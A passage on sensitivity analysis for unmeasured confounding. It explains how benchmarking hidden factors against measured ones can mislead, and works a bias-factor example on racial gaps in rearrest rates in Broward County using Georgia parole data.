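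McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, warn that a researcher could make a result look robust through the choice of measured factors used as a benchmark. If several variables carry much the same information, removing them one at a time makes each look unimportant, although together they may matter a lot. McClean and colleagues build the benchmark into the analysis by assuming that hidden confounding is at most some multiple of measured confounding. This makes the choice explicit and allows for uncertainty about the benchmark, but the researcher still has to defend the multiple. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that there is no inherent reason to expect measured factors to be informative enough about hidden ones.

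Benchmarks can also be wrong for a technical reason that Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) try to correct in *Making sense of sensitivity*. CRAN's *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking*, a guide to software for their method, gives an example in which a treatment has no effect. Two unrelated factors, one measured and one hidden, influence both the treatment and the outcome in the same way. Leaving out the hidden factor creates a false effect of 0.5. It also makes the measured factor appear to explain only 10% of the remaining variation in the outcome, when the equally strong hidden factor explains 33%. An analyst might therefore wrongly conclude that a hidden factor as strong as the measured one couldn't be responsible for the effect.

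The Georgia parole data might serve as a benchmark for Broward County. In the corrected Broward file, 43% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants had a new arrest, a risk ratio of 1.43. By Ding and VanderWeele's formula, a hidden factor that doubles the risk of a new arrest would have to be at least 2.5 times as common among Black defendants to account for that ratio.

An analyst could calculate both numbers for the lack of a high school diploma among Georgia parolees. Suppose, using invented figures, that 45% of Black parolees and 35% of white parolees had no diploma, and that lacking one made rearrest 1.2 times as likely. The bias factor would be only 1.04. A similar hidden factor in Broward County could explain very little of the gap on its own. But hidden factors can act together, and the analyst would then have to compare the riskiest combination of education, income and neighborhood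 with the safest, which could be a much larger difference.

Education is the most usable benchmark in the Georgia file, which has no income data and contains only poor measures of neighborhood and work. But parolees in Georgia may differ from people awaiting trial in Florida.
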